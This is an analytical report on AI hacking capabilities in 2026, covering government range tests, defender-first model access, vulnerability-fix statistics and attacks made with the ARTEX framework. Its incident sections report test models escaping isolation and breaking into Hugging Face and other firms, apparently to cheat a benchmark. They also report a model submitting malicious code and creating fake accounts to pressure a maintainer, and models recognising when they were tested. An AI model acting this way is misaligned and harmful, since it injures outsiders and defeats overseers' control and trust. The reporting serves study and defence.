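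This gap comes close to measuring what Toner calls the adaptation buffer. If the same gap held, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November, between March and June 2027. AISI cautions that the earlier gap does not predict whether open-weight developers can repeat the more recent jumps, so the dates may be later. They may also be earlier, because the gap had been shrinking.

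The NCSC's annual review followed on 3 November. The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. He attributed the risk to AI letting attackers find and exploit old weaknesses on a new scale, rather than to new kinds of attack. The NCSC also judged it "highly likely" that a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure would use AI-powered malware by 2028, and expected China and Russia to use AI routinely in cyber operations by then.

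These forecasts rest on more than range scores. *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, the NCSC's assessment of the threat to 2028, says the agency's assessors draw on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and public sources. Outsiders can check AISI's published numbers but not the intelligence, so they can't tell how much each contributed.

On 1 December, the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risks. It advised them to put fewer systems on the internet and install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. It also said that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* points out that nothing in the advice was new except the speed.

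### What the tests added

In an earlier assessment covering the period to 2027, the NCSC had already forecast that AI tools would enable more states and criminals to break into systems, and warned that poor security would give them more opportunities. These predictions did not depend on cyber-range tests, which mainly added dates and quantities.

AISI's tests provide measurements that incident reports can't easily supply. A company that reports an attack usually can't tell how many others went unnoticed. AISI knows how many attempts it made, what each one cost and where each one stopped. It can give the same task to successive models and measure the trend. It can also test a model before release, whereas incident reports are written only after someone has been attacked.

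The public did not get the full benefit of that last advantage with Zero Energy. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model about two weeks before Constantin's article of 2 December. Organisations therefore heard about the result after the model was on sale. However, OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability "Critical" at launch, and the public version had safeguards.

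Incident reports are better than tests at showing what attackers do. According to Epoch AI, a research group, sceptics argued in the spring that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet GPT-5.5's launch brought no catastrophe. The sceptics were right that ability in a test doesn't translate directly into attacks, because criminals also need access, a motive and a way to make money. As late as the November review, experts had seen no rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Later that month, however, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, which it dated to September. The Five Eyes estimate of months was therefore about right, as defenders had roughly three months.

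### Who acted on the warnings

Software makers acted fastest. By September they were issuing patches at record rates, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Horne said in November that Linux kernel developers had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. Many vendors were using capable models to look for flaws themselves, including through the restricted release of Mythos Preview, so range scores were probably not the main cause of the increase in patching.

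In August, OpenAI delayed the release of Astra, then its forthcoming model, after it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. Days later, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol to help companies prepare for autonomous attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The delay is probably the clearest case of a test changing a decision, because OpenAI both tested the model and controlled it.

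The British government began using AI on its own networks. Project DROMOS, planned as a four-week pilot, expanded into live government systems, and its early results include hundreds of potential security problems, some of them critical. The government also plans a £70 million centre at the NCSC to find vulnerabilities across the economy, and has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defensive agents.

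For ordinary organisations the evidence is less encouraging. In November the NCSC was still finding that even state-linked hackers often used flaws that already had patches. Most businesses in the UK survey that Murphy and Stone cite had no policy of installing updates within two weeks, so patching within hours, as advised, would be far beyond their normal practice. Higher scores on Zero Energy do not solve staff shortages at small manufacturers.

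NCSC officials describe the balance between attack and defence in different ways. In the agency's September warning, Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, wrote that defenders cannot use AI the way attackers do. One reason is that an attacker's agent can tell at once whether an exploit worked, while a defensive agent often has no clear sign of success. In its annual review, the NCSC expects the "structural advantage" to stay with defenders, who own their networks and can change them. Both views can be true if defenders need time to use that control to protect their networks. The NCSC concedes that the advantage requires direction, investment and disciplined adoption, and the firms most at risk tend to lack all three.

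### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, an OpenAI test harmed another company. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a benchmark built by university researchers, to measure the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal-only research model. The benchmark's 898 tasks are based on flaws in real software, and each requires a model to turn a reported vulnerability into a working exploit.

OpenAI ran the test in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet, with some safeguards disabled to measure the models' full abilities. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Willison (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that they did so to cheat on the test by stealing the answers. OpenAI's technical report describes the intrusion as an unintended by-product of the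 models' attempts to solve the test, and attributes most of the activity to the internal model.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI publicly identified its own models as the source. The intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models or datasets, and it verified that its published software was clean. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Hugging Face hit by AI agent intrusion in production* that the company was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected any customer data.

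Modal Labs, another technology company, said OpenAI's agent had reached it as well as Hugging Face, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI also found that the agents had used other third parties' publicly exposed credentials in the attack.

The known damage was small compared with JadePuffer's destruction of whole databases, partly because the models were searching for test answers, which didn't require encrypting or deleting anything. A model with the same access and a more destructive goal could have done much more harm, because Hugging Face distributes software and models to many other organisations.

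OpenAI's report also describes signs of trouble before the intrusion. Agents behaved unexpectedly in May and caused an outage in early July. Outsiders can reasonably ask why testing continued, though the significance of the May episode may have been much harder to see at the time.

The company published its technical report on 26 August, along with OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, published a separate investigation. OpenAI's plan includes stricter network controls around research systems, regular automated security tests, better alerts, monitoring of models' written reasoning and a centralised process for handling incidents. OpenAI also says the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe.

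If this last claim is correct, testers could easily keep a separate monitor running when they switch off a model's refusals. They have to switch off the refusals to find out what the model can do, but a monitor that only watches and raises an alarm doesn't reduce the score.

### Other tests that reached real systems

Like OpenAI's models, models from Google, Anthropic and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations that summer. Martin's outlet, The Record, reported that Google's Gemini had breached three companies during a security test. Martin reports that most of the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. That makes the accidents more worrying in one respect, because a model doesn't need exceptional ability to harm an outsider whose password has been exposed.

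AISI had an accident of its own in July, while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to support the submission and pressure the project's maintainer. AISI reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. The maintainer still had to deal with the code and the fake accounts, so "no harm" is best read as no known damage to systems.

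AISI then replayed the scenario to find out why the model had done it. The model attacked just as often when AISI told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, which suggests that it had not simply mistaken the target for part of the exercise. When asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays but said more often that they were being tested, so the replays cannot fully separate better behaviour from a better ability to recognise tests. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, October 2026) called the original conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

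### Early warning against accidental harm

The testers' best argument is that AI companies are building these models anyway. Without tests, OpenAI would have had less reason to delay Astra, and governments could not have known how fast the danger was growing until there were victims. The published results seem to help attackers very little. A criminal can use a success rate and a price to choose a model, but a released framework such as Cochise provides much more help. Testing probably speeds attackers up very little, so it shortens the exposure window if defenders gain even a few weeks.

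This measure leaves out the harm done by the accidents. Nobody leaked a model to criminals, so attackers gained nothing directly, but the tests caused intrusions on outsiders who had not consented to them. Happe and colleagues compare the most dangerous hacking models to pathogens that require high-security laboratories, and say that researchers should test a model able to sabotage critical infrastructure only in isolated environments. The Hugging Face case shows the limits of that rule, since OpenAI believed its environment was isolated. The audited ranges that Zhuo and colleagues propose would need outside checks on their isolation.

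Testers also want more realistic tests, which tend to be more dangerous. In April, AISI planned to track how AI-driven penetration tests perform on real systems and to add active monitoring and incident response to its ranges, which so far cannot show whether an alert security team would stop these models. Hugging Face accidentally supplied some of the missing evidence when its staff detected the intrusion and analysed it largely with AI, although a commercial model's safeguards blocked part of the work. Willison sees this as the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms defence. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of security chiefs reviewed, drew lessons from the intrusion for other companies within two weeks.

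Testers can get similar evidence with permission, as Lin and colleagues did on a university's live network. A company that agreed to such a test would learn whether its own alarms worked, which it can't learn from a score on Zero Energy. But the models of 2026 are much more capable than those Lin and colleagues used, and a person watching the screen may not be quick enough to stop a model that strays outside the agreed network.

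## Claude Mythos Preview: giving defenders access first

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. It gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing rather than selling it to the public. A restricted release like this is meant to let defenders prepare before attackers have anything as good.

### The terms of Project Glasswing

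Anthropic's eleven launch partners were the cloud and software companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the programme's home page. Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, and committed up to $100 million in credits to cover these charges. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. The partners were to use the model for defensive work, and Anthropic promised to share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

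Anthropic explained the restriction in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May. It said that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model, and that several companies would soon have equally capable models. The partners therefore had limited time to find and fix flaws. Anthropic was trying to shorten the exposure window by helping defenders prepare sooner without giving attackers the same capabilities sooner.

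On 2 June, in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company extended access to about 150 more organisations, provided they met its security requirements.

### Firefox

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has published the most detailed results of any participant. Firefox 150, released in April, contained fixes for 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger the high-severity flaws. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs altogether in April, compared with a 2025 average of 21.5 a month, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026).

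Mythos Preview found roughly 310 of the 423, or nearly three-quarters. Outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla found a further 111 internally, about a third of them with Mythos Preview (included in the 310) and the rest with other models or older techniques.

Mozilla's existing system and staff also helped a lot. Mozilla had built the system around an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to search for flaws, test them, remove duplicates and track the fixes. Monthly fixes had already risen to between 60 and 70 in February and March, about three times the 2025 average, before Mozilla switched most of the searching to Mythos Preview. More than 100 people then contributed code to the repairs. A company with the same model but without the staff or the system would have ended up mostly with a long list of unfixed flaws.

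A high rating also doesn't mean that an attacker could have taken over a computer. Mozilla bases the rating on the kind of crash a flaw causes and seldom checks whether anyone could exploit it. An attacker usually has to combine several flaws to get through the browser's layers of protection. In Mozilla's logs, the models repeatedly tried one route out of the browser's sandbox and failed, because engineers had closed it entirely with an earlier design change. This is good evidence for the safer design that Happe and colleagues recommend, since the change stopped attacks without anyone needing to find the individual flaws.

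TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, as writing: "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively". That is believable for Mozilla because it controls its own code, employs the people who fix it and delivers updates automatically.

### From flaws found to fixes installed

Anthropic's roughly 50 initial partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in about the first month. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Anthropic has not published how many of the flaws the partners found they also fixed, because it withholds details until users have had time to update.

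The open-source findings are easier to check because Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws its models, including Mythos Preview and its successors, find in open-source projects.

| Stage | Count on 2 November 2026 | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 37,966 | Everything the models flagged, before any check |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Real flaws among the 6,376 that outside firms reviewed |
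| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 1,862 reviewed reports and 3,225 sent without outside review |
| Fix issued | 629 | Fixes that maintainers released after a report |
| Fix installed | Unknown | Nobody has published a figure |

Maintainers had therefore fixed about 12% of what Anthropic reported to them, and less than 2% of what the models flagged. The first percentage is the fairer measure, since maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't heard about. It may still rise, because many of the reports were recent.

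The 94.2% confirmation rate covers only the candidates that the firms had reviewed, about 17% of the total. It also counts flaws that were already reported and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. The model also tends to overrate severity. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that it rated high or critical. They confirmed that 1,587 were real but rated only 1,094 high or critical.

The security company VulnCheck drew a much harsher conclusion in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted only 217 fixes and called the result "a staggering failure". Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) traces the difference between 217 and 629 to how each count defines a fix. The lower number covers entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, while the higher number covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released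 a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The higher number is the better measure of repairs. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its article by promoting its products.

VulnCheck also misreads the rise in entries marked as duplicates, from 2 to 1,670 between September and November, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports sat waiting. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a case where two of Anthropic's own findings turned out to be the same bug, so the rise reflects untidy record-keeping more than delay.

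VulnCheck reports that attackers had exploited only two of 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and concludes that the flaws are not much use to attackers. The flaws may also have gone unexploited because Anthropic told the maintainers first, which is how coordinated disclosure should work. Mosk's finding that exploitation stayed flat while vendors' disclosures doubled is open to the same two explanations.

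No source gives numbers for the last stage, and a fix protects nobody until people install it. The delay before installation is becoming more dangerous. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, which weakens the custom of temporarily keeping details secret. Open-source projects have particular trouble hiding such clues because they usually fix their code in public.

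### How much the model itself added

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and separated two abilities that news reports often merged, exploiting flaws and finding them.

To measure exploitation ability, the researchers combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and plotted models' scores over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two models had scored about the same in earlier comparisons, partly because some testers used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models were close to the maximum score on the older benchmarks.

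The review reached no firm conclusion about finding flaws. Twenty-one notable organisations recorded 142% more high and critical flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Glasswing also paid for extensive searching, so weaker models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This is limited evidence that those models could have found the flaws themselves, because recognising a flaw is easier than finding an unknown one in a large project.

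Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. Anthony Grieco, a Cisco executive, described the benefit similarly in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), and added that the model scans large amounts of code much faster. Fewer false alarms could matter a lot, because people have had more reports than they have time to check.

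This split both strengthens and weakens the case for restriction. The large, well-measured gain was in writing exploits, which attackers need most. Defenders mostly need to find and fix flaws, and the models already on sale may have been nearly as useful for that. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a code-scanning product for business customers, users patched more than 2,100 flaws with the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7. By the same date, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 2,100 may include many minor flaws. Anthropic attributes the gap mainly to the fact that businesses were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

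### How long the head start lasted

The shortest estimate of the defenders' head start is a few weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, and Happe and colleagues describe its abilities as comparable to Mythos Preview's, though it ranks clearly lower for exploitation on Epoch AI's index. By mid-May OpenAI also had GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work. Outside tests suggested that it matched Mythos Preview at finding bugs and writing exploits, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

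At first, OpenAI restricted access less than Anthropic did. It released the general model and gave only security professionals the version with fewer safeguards, as it did again in August with GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public entirely, even for ordinary programming. The two companies' policies then converged. On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. It blocked dual-use security work in Fable 5 and kept the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 for vetted organisations.

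The general release would have ended defenders' head start only if attackers could get past the blocks. The 150 or so organisations that joined on 2 June had only a week with a model of this class before everyone else could buy one, but their version could still do security work that Fable 5 refused.

Open-weight models are a more important limit. If AISI's earlier gap holds, they would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Epoch AI's index gives a similar estimate. It places Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend in April, so the trend would reach the same level in November 2026, or between July 2026 and May 2027 using the wider interval.

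A reasonable estimate is that the public could use a comparable model with safeguards two months after the launch, and that anyone could run one without safeguards after four to seven months. Britain's NCSC dates a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks to September, five months after the launch. But those attacks used old weaknesses and cheap models, so they don't show that attackers had a model comparable to Mythos Preview.

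Four to seven months is plenty of time for Mozilla to patch its software. Anthropic found that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, so even a slower vendor could fix many of them within those months. That period is far too short for the organisations in Cyentia's data, which took around 900 days to fix half of their Linux and SAP vulnerabilities.

### Whether defenders can use the lead

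Defenders face other obstacles besides slow patching. Dave Chismon argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. His argument starts from a maxim by the security researcher Halvar Flake, which Martin quotes: "All offensive problems are technical problems, and all defensive problems are political problems."

An attacker whose exploit fails can usually try again. A defender's agent often has no clear sign that an action worked, and it acts on systems that people are using. A faulty patch can cut off employees' remote access, and a new firewall rule can stop a business from taking orders. Because a mistake can do as much damage as an attack, Chismon concludes that a person, who works at human speed, has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

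Mozilla's experience suggests that early access to a better model speeds up defenders' search for flaws in their own code but does little to get fixes approved and installed. Its system prompted the model to write a test that made the browser misbehave, then ran the test to see whether it did. This gives defenders the same clear signal that attackers have, and a mistake harms nobody because the browser is running on a test machine. Searching one's own code is therefore a technical problem even for a defender. Political problems begin when somebody has to approve a fix, interrupt a service to install it or persuade a supplier to act.

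Chismon accepts that organisations can still do a lot. The NCSC advises them to begin with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat reports for human analysts. It advises judging any further automation by its reach and impact, how critical the affected system is, how predictable the action is and whether someone can reverse it. Chismon also warns organisations against neglecting ordinary security while they wait for defensive agents.

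The cURL project shows how faster vulnerability searches can strain a team that stays the same size. Its maintainers tried submission forms, AI-text detection and reputation checks, but none of these stopped the worthless reports. They then ended the project's rewards for reporting vulnerabilities, but according to Happe and colleagues, this did not reduce submissions either. The maintainers also began using AI tools themselves. Meanwhile, good reports replaced the worthless ones, but checking them still took hours a day.

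Mythos Preview made little difference to cURL at first. A scan in May produced five findings labelled as confirmed, but after hours of review the maintainers accepted only one, as a low-severity vulnerability. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, saw no sign that the model found more than earlier tools had. cURL was an unusually hard test because people had already audited it heavily and run several AI scanners over it.

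On 8 October Anthropic began offering open-source projects an opt-in scanning service. Participating projects can ask for reports that no person has checked, and Anthropic sent thousands of them. According to VulnCheck, which took the count from a LinkedIn post by Stenberg, cURL rejected 19 of 34 such reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had nine left to assess. On 26 October, citing an "avalanche" of reports from all sources, cURL stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws and began requiring people to file them in public.

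That rule is a sensible way to save time, but it removes the private period in which maintainers could fix a flaw before attackers read about it. For minor flaws, this probably does little harm. If projects with more serious backlogs did the same, the volume of findings would have defeated part of the purpose of coordinated disclosure. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to report more slowly.

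Two industry groups are trying to reduce the load on maintainers. Athena, a coalition of about two dozen companies led by the software supplier Chainguard, removes duplicate reports and sends maintainers the rest in batches. By late June it had processed more than 20,000 findings and written over 2,000 patches for 500 projects, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). The Linux Foundation's Akrites provides a shared incident response team and a standard disclosure process. Athena's approach looks more promising than sending more reports because a patch leaves the maintainer less to do, though someone still has to check that it is correct.

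Anthropic's own spending is less well matched to the shortage because it is mostly credit for using its models, which can help draft patches but can't pay volunteers to review them. The original commitment was $100 million in credits and $4 million in cash. In August Anthropic added a $35 million fund for open-source security, also in credits.

### Who is left out

The first partners were mostly among the world's largest technology companies. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the policy institute IAPS, calls this kind of defender-first arrangement "differential access." Choosing these partners is easy to defend because one repair to Windows, Linux or Firefox reaches many people outside Glasswing. A hospital that uses Firefox, for example, benefits without needing access to the model.

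A hospital doesn't benefit in the same way if its weak point is software written for that hospital alone, or an old, misconfigured server. Small organisations get only some of the protection, and they also have to install the extra patches that large vendors are issuing, with no extra staff.

Access also depends on governments. Anthropic had to withdraw Mythos 5 after the US government imposed export controls, and later restored access for a set of US organisations with official approval, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Happe and colleagues note that the US government opposed giving Mythos to more companies, and they worry that American and Chinese companies could decide who can defend themselves. A European utility that relied on such a model could lose it for reasons unrelated to its conduct.

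Safeguards can also block defenders who have access to a model. Hugging Face's staff turned to an open-weight model after the OpenAI intrusion because Anthropic's Opus refused to help them investigate. Anthropic already had a Cyber Verification Program that relaxed the safeguards for approved professionals, but an organisation has to apply and wait, so the program is little use to one already under attack.

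Supporters of wide access can argue that restriction denies help to the defenders with the fewest alternatives, while determined attackers find other models. They can also cite Epoch AI's doubts about how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. The best argument for restriction is that a company can widen access later but cannot take back an ability once attackers have used it. The model's lead was in writing exploits, and an immediate open release would have given criminals that ability before Mozilla had fixed a few hundred flaws.

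In August Anthropic found a partial alternative to withholding the model or releasing it without limits. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products in which the model works in the background and the customer receives only a result, such as a list of flaws in their own code with suggested patches. The customer can't ask it for an exploit. This suits the evidence better than either of the other options, because most defenders get the help they need without access to the ability that makes the model dangerous. A detailed description of a flaw still helps anyone who wants to exploit it, so the provider has to make sure that customers scan only code they own.

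At launch, the Claude Security version was available only to customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans, and a person had to approve every patch. A small manufacturer that writes no software has little code to scan, so it would gain more from a supplier that installs its updates, or from an emergency arrangement that lets responders use a capable model on the day of a break-in.

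## ARTEX: an open testing tool used in attacks

In July, a developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX, a complete attack framework, on the code-sharing site GitHub as a free tool for penetration testing. Attackers were using it within weeks. By contrast, the products Anthropic announced in August gave customers a list of flaws in their own code but no access to the model that could exploit them. ARTEX's release is the most direct test so far of whether making offensive AI tools public speeds up attacks.

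ARTEX contains no language model of its own. According to Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), a user connects an outside model and gives ARTEX a target and a goal. One agent plans the work, and others carry it out with existing security tools while the framework keeps a shared record of what they find. Cochise and ARTEMIS had already divided the work in a similar way.

### From release to official warnings

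The developer released ARTEX in July 2026, and attackers had begun using it by August, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). Cisco Talos also dates the release to July, but *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) dates it to August. Within ten weeks, an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 GitHub users had starred the project, which is similar to bookmarking it.

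In late September and early October, an intruder used ARTEX and several language models to break into South Korean financial institutions, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). The FBI says the attacks on these institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. The security company CrowdStrike made the link to ARTEX public on 7 October in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026).

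The developer responded the next day that ARTEX was meant for authorised testing and that malicious actors had abused it. The developer denied any responsibility for their crimes and took the code off GitHub. This kind of abuse was easy to foresee by 2026. Criminals had been discussing HexStrike AI, a similar open tool, in 2025, and Anthropic's report on the espionage campaign came out eight months before ARTEX.

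On 22 October the European Commission noticed the first signs of an attack on its systems. Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, reports more than ten days of disruption to payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements. Some of the disruption may have come from the Commission taking several services offline as a precaution. The Commission found no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand. It confirmed the attack on 19 November, after POLITICO had reported it, and a spokesperson said that publicising defensive measures could make them less effective. That may be true, but the public had no account of the attack to learn from for four weeks.

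The FBI published its notice on 13 November. On 24 November, Britain's NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post in which it reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin reports that the agency identified ARTEX as the framework getting the most attention and named five others, and adds that "different tools come and go". On 1 December, the US cybersecurity agency CISA circulated an alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). CISA had responded to "numerous" incidents involving such frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations.

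Attackers therefore had at least five weeks with ARTEX before CrowdStrike's report and at least ten before the FBI's public notice.

### Official attributions and press reports

Investigators have to establish which tool an intruder used and who the intruder was, and the evidence is often stronger for one than for the other.

| Incident | Source for the use of ARTEX | Source for the attacker's identity |
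|---|---|---|
| South Korean financial institutions | Security company, then US officials | Security company, unconfirmed |
| ConnectWise, a maker of IT management software | US officials | Technology company |
| European Commission | Press report citing an EU official | Nobody has named the attacker publicly |
| Espionage campaign reported on 29 October | Security company | Security company |

*CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike thinks the attacker in the Korean case may be a 26-year-old in Guangdong, China, but cannot confirm it.

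It is unclear how many customer accounts the attackers got into in the ConnectWise case. The FBI's notice says that the compromise of the company's backup customers "enabled access" to more than 2,250 further customer accounts. A copy of the notice in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), published six days later, says that it resulted in "attempted sign-ins" to them. Attempted sign-ins can fail, so the attackers may have got into far fewer.

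The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that the attackers had used AI tools. The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026) cites an EU official for the name ARTEX. The official told POLITICO that the EU institutions' own security team had identified the tool.

The public claims that governments use ARTEX come mainly from companies. Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to Chinese state-backed hackers, and Amazon described "disparate Chinese-nexus threat groups". CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) attributes a campaign against several high-value targets to a group the company already tracked. All three companies point to China, which is some corroboration, but outsiders can rarely check such attributions. The summary of the FBI's notice refers only to "a variety of malicious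 cyber actors".

Some recent incidents may also be wrongly blamed on ARTEX. The FBI published its notice during a run of outages at Microsoft 365, the US aviation authority and several banks, but officials have not linked any of them to the tool, according to *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026). *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) lists recent breaches at nine US government bodies, but CISA would not say how many agencies attackers had breached with AI frameworks. The list alone is not evidence that ARTEX was involved in any particular breach.

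### Counting consoles

Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026), published on 5 November, counts 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, of which 1,608 were live and publicly accessible at the time. The FBI gives a similar figure, from another security company, Censys, of over 1,600 exposed consoles, the control panels from which people run the tool.

These figures count consoles, not victims. An attacker can target dozens of organisations from one console, while a researcher or an authorised tester can run one without attacking anybody. The scans also miss consoles behind firewalls, and the FBI thinks the true number of installations is probably much higher. Nobody has published how many of the consoles belong to attackers.

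ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), citing The Hacker News, gives a later and much larger count of 8,427 exposed consoles in crawl data from 1 June to 24 November. This is a running total over almost six months, so it is not directly comparable with Check Point's snapshot of 1,608 live systems.

Figures on the victims' side are vaguer. Incident response firms told Reuters that they had seen between 30% and 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. These figures cover all breaches, whatever tool the attackers used.

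### Old weaknesses, more break-ins

The NCSC said that the frameworks offer no new capability that a typical attacker would lack, yet it also said that they all contribute to "an uplift in capability". Both can be true, because the frameworks could let attackers do much more of what they can already do.

For example, suppose a company has 200 systems facing the internet, and one of them still has its default password. An intruder with time to try 20 of them at random will find the weak one 10% of the time. An agent that uses the same method on all 200 will find it every time.

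Reports of real attacks are consistent with this. The FBI says ARTEX is particularly good at finding weaknesses in systems that get little attention, such as supplier portals, employee apps and old services nobody has retired. The NCSC warns that an agent can find a forgotten key in minutes, where previously it might have gone unnoticed for years.

The NCSC's reassurance also depends on who counts as a typical attacker. Professional intruders already know the techniques, but for beginners the capability is new in practice. The FBI says that people with minimal technical expertise can use ARTEX to run complex attacks on several targets at once.

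Attacks have also become cheaper. Amazon described an operation in which attackers used ARTEX to steal credentials for AI models, then used those credentials to pay for the search for more. In Zhuo and colleagues' profit formula, this pushes the cost of an attempt close to zero, so almost any success rate becomes profitable.

The finding that attackers use only known weaknesses may already have an exception. Amazon reported in late November that Chinese hackers had allegedly used Cairn, another of the frameworks, to discover a zero-day while breaking into several Asian universities. If so, the finding may not hold for long beyond the attacks of autumn 2026, since anyone can connect a stronger model to these frameworks.

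Saying that the frameworks add no new capability is a weak answer to the acceleration objection. That objection requires only that attackers could do harm sooner or more often, even with existing techniques, and both agencies say the frameworks have made attacks faster and more numerous.

### Attacks without ARTEX

It is much harder to say how many of these attacks the release caused. Cisco Talos thinks the open release and the surviving copies "almost certainly facilitated adoption" by different groups. That is very likely true of ARTEX, but many of those groups might otherwise have adopted another tool.

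The attackers had many tools to choose from. Together, CISA and the NCSC name eight frameworks, and Cisco Talos found more than 700 copies of one of them, PentAGI, reachable on the internet in November. HexStrike AI had been available since 2025. Marchive (2026), in *Test d’intrusion : ces frameworks agentiques détournés à des fins malveillantes*, notes that even Microsoft's global security chief reacted to ARTEX, but stresses that there are many other tools like it. Shaun Williams of the security company SentinelOne told The Record that the main lesson was the wide availability of such tools, not the use of ARTEX in particular.

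The timing gives the objection some support. The NCSC dates the rise in attacks to September, when ARTEX had been public for about two months. If the older frameworks had been just as good, attackers could have caused the same rise earlier.

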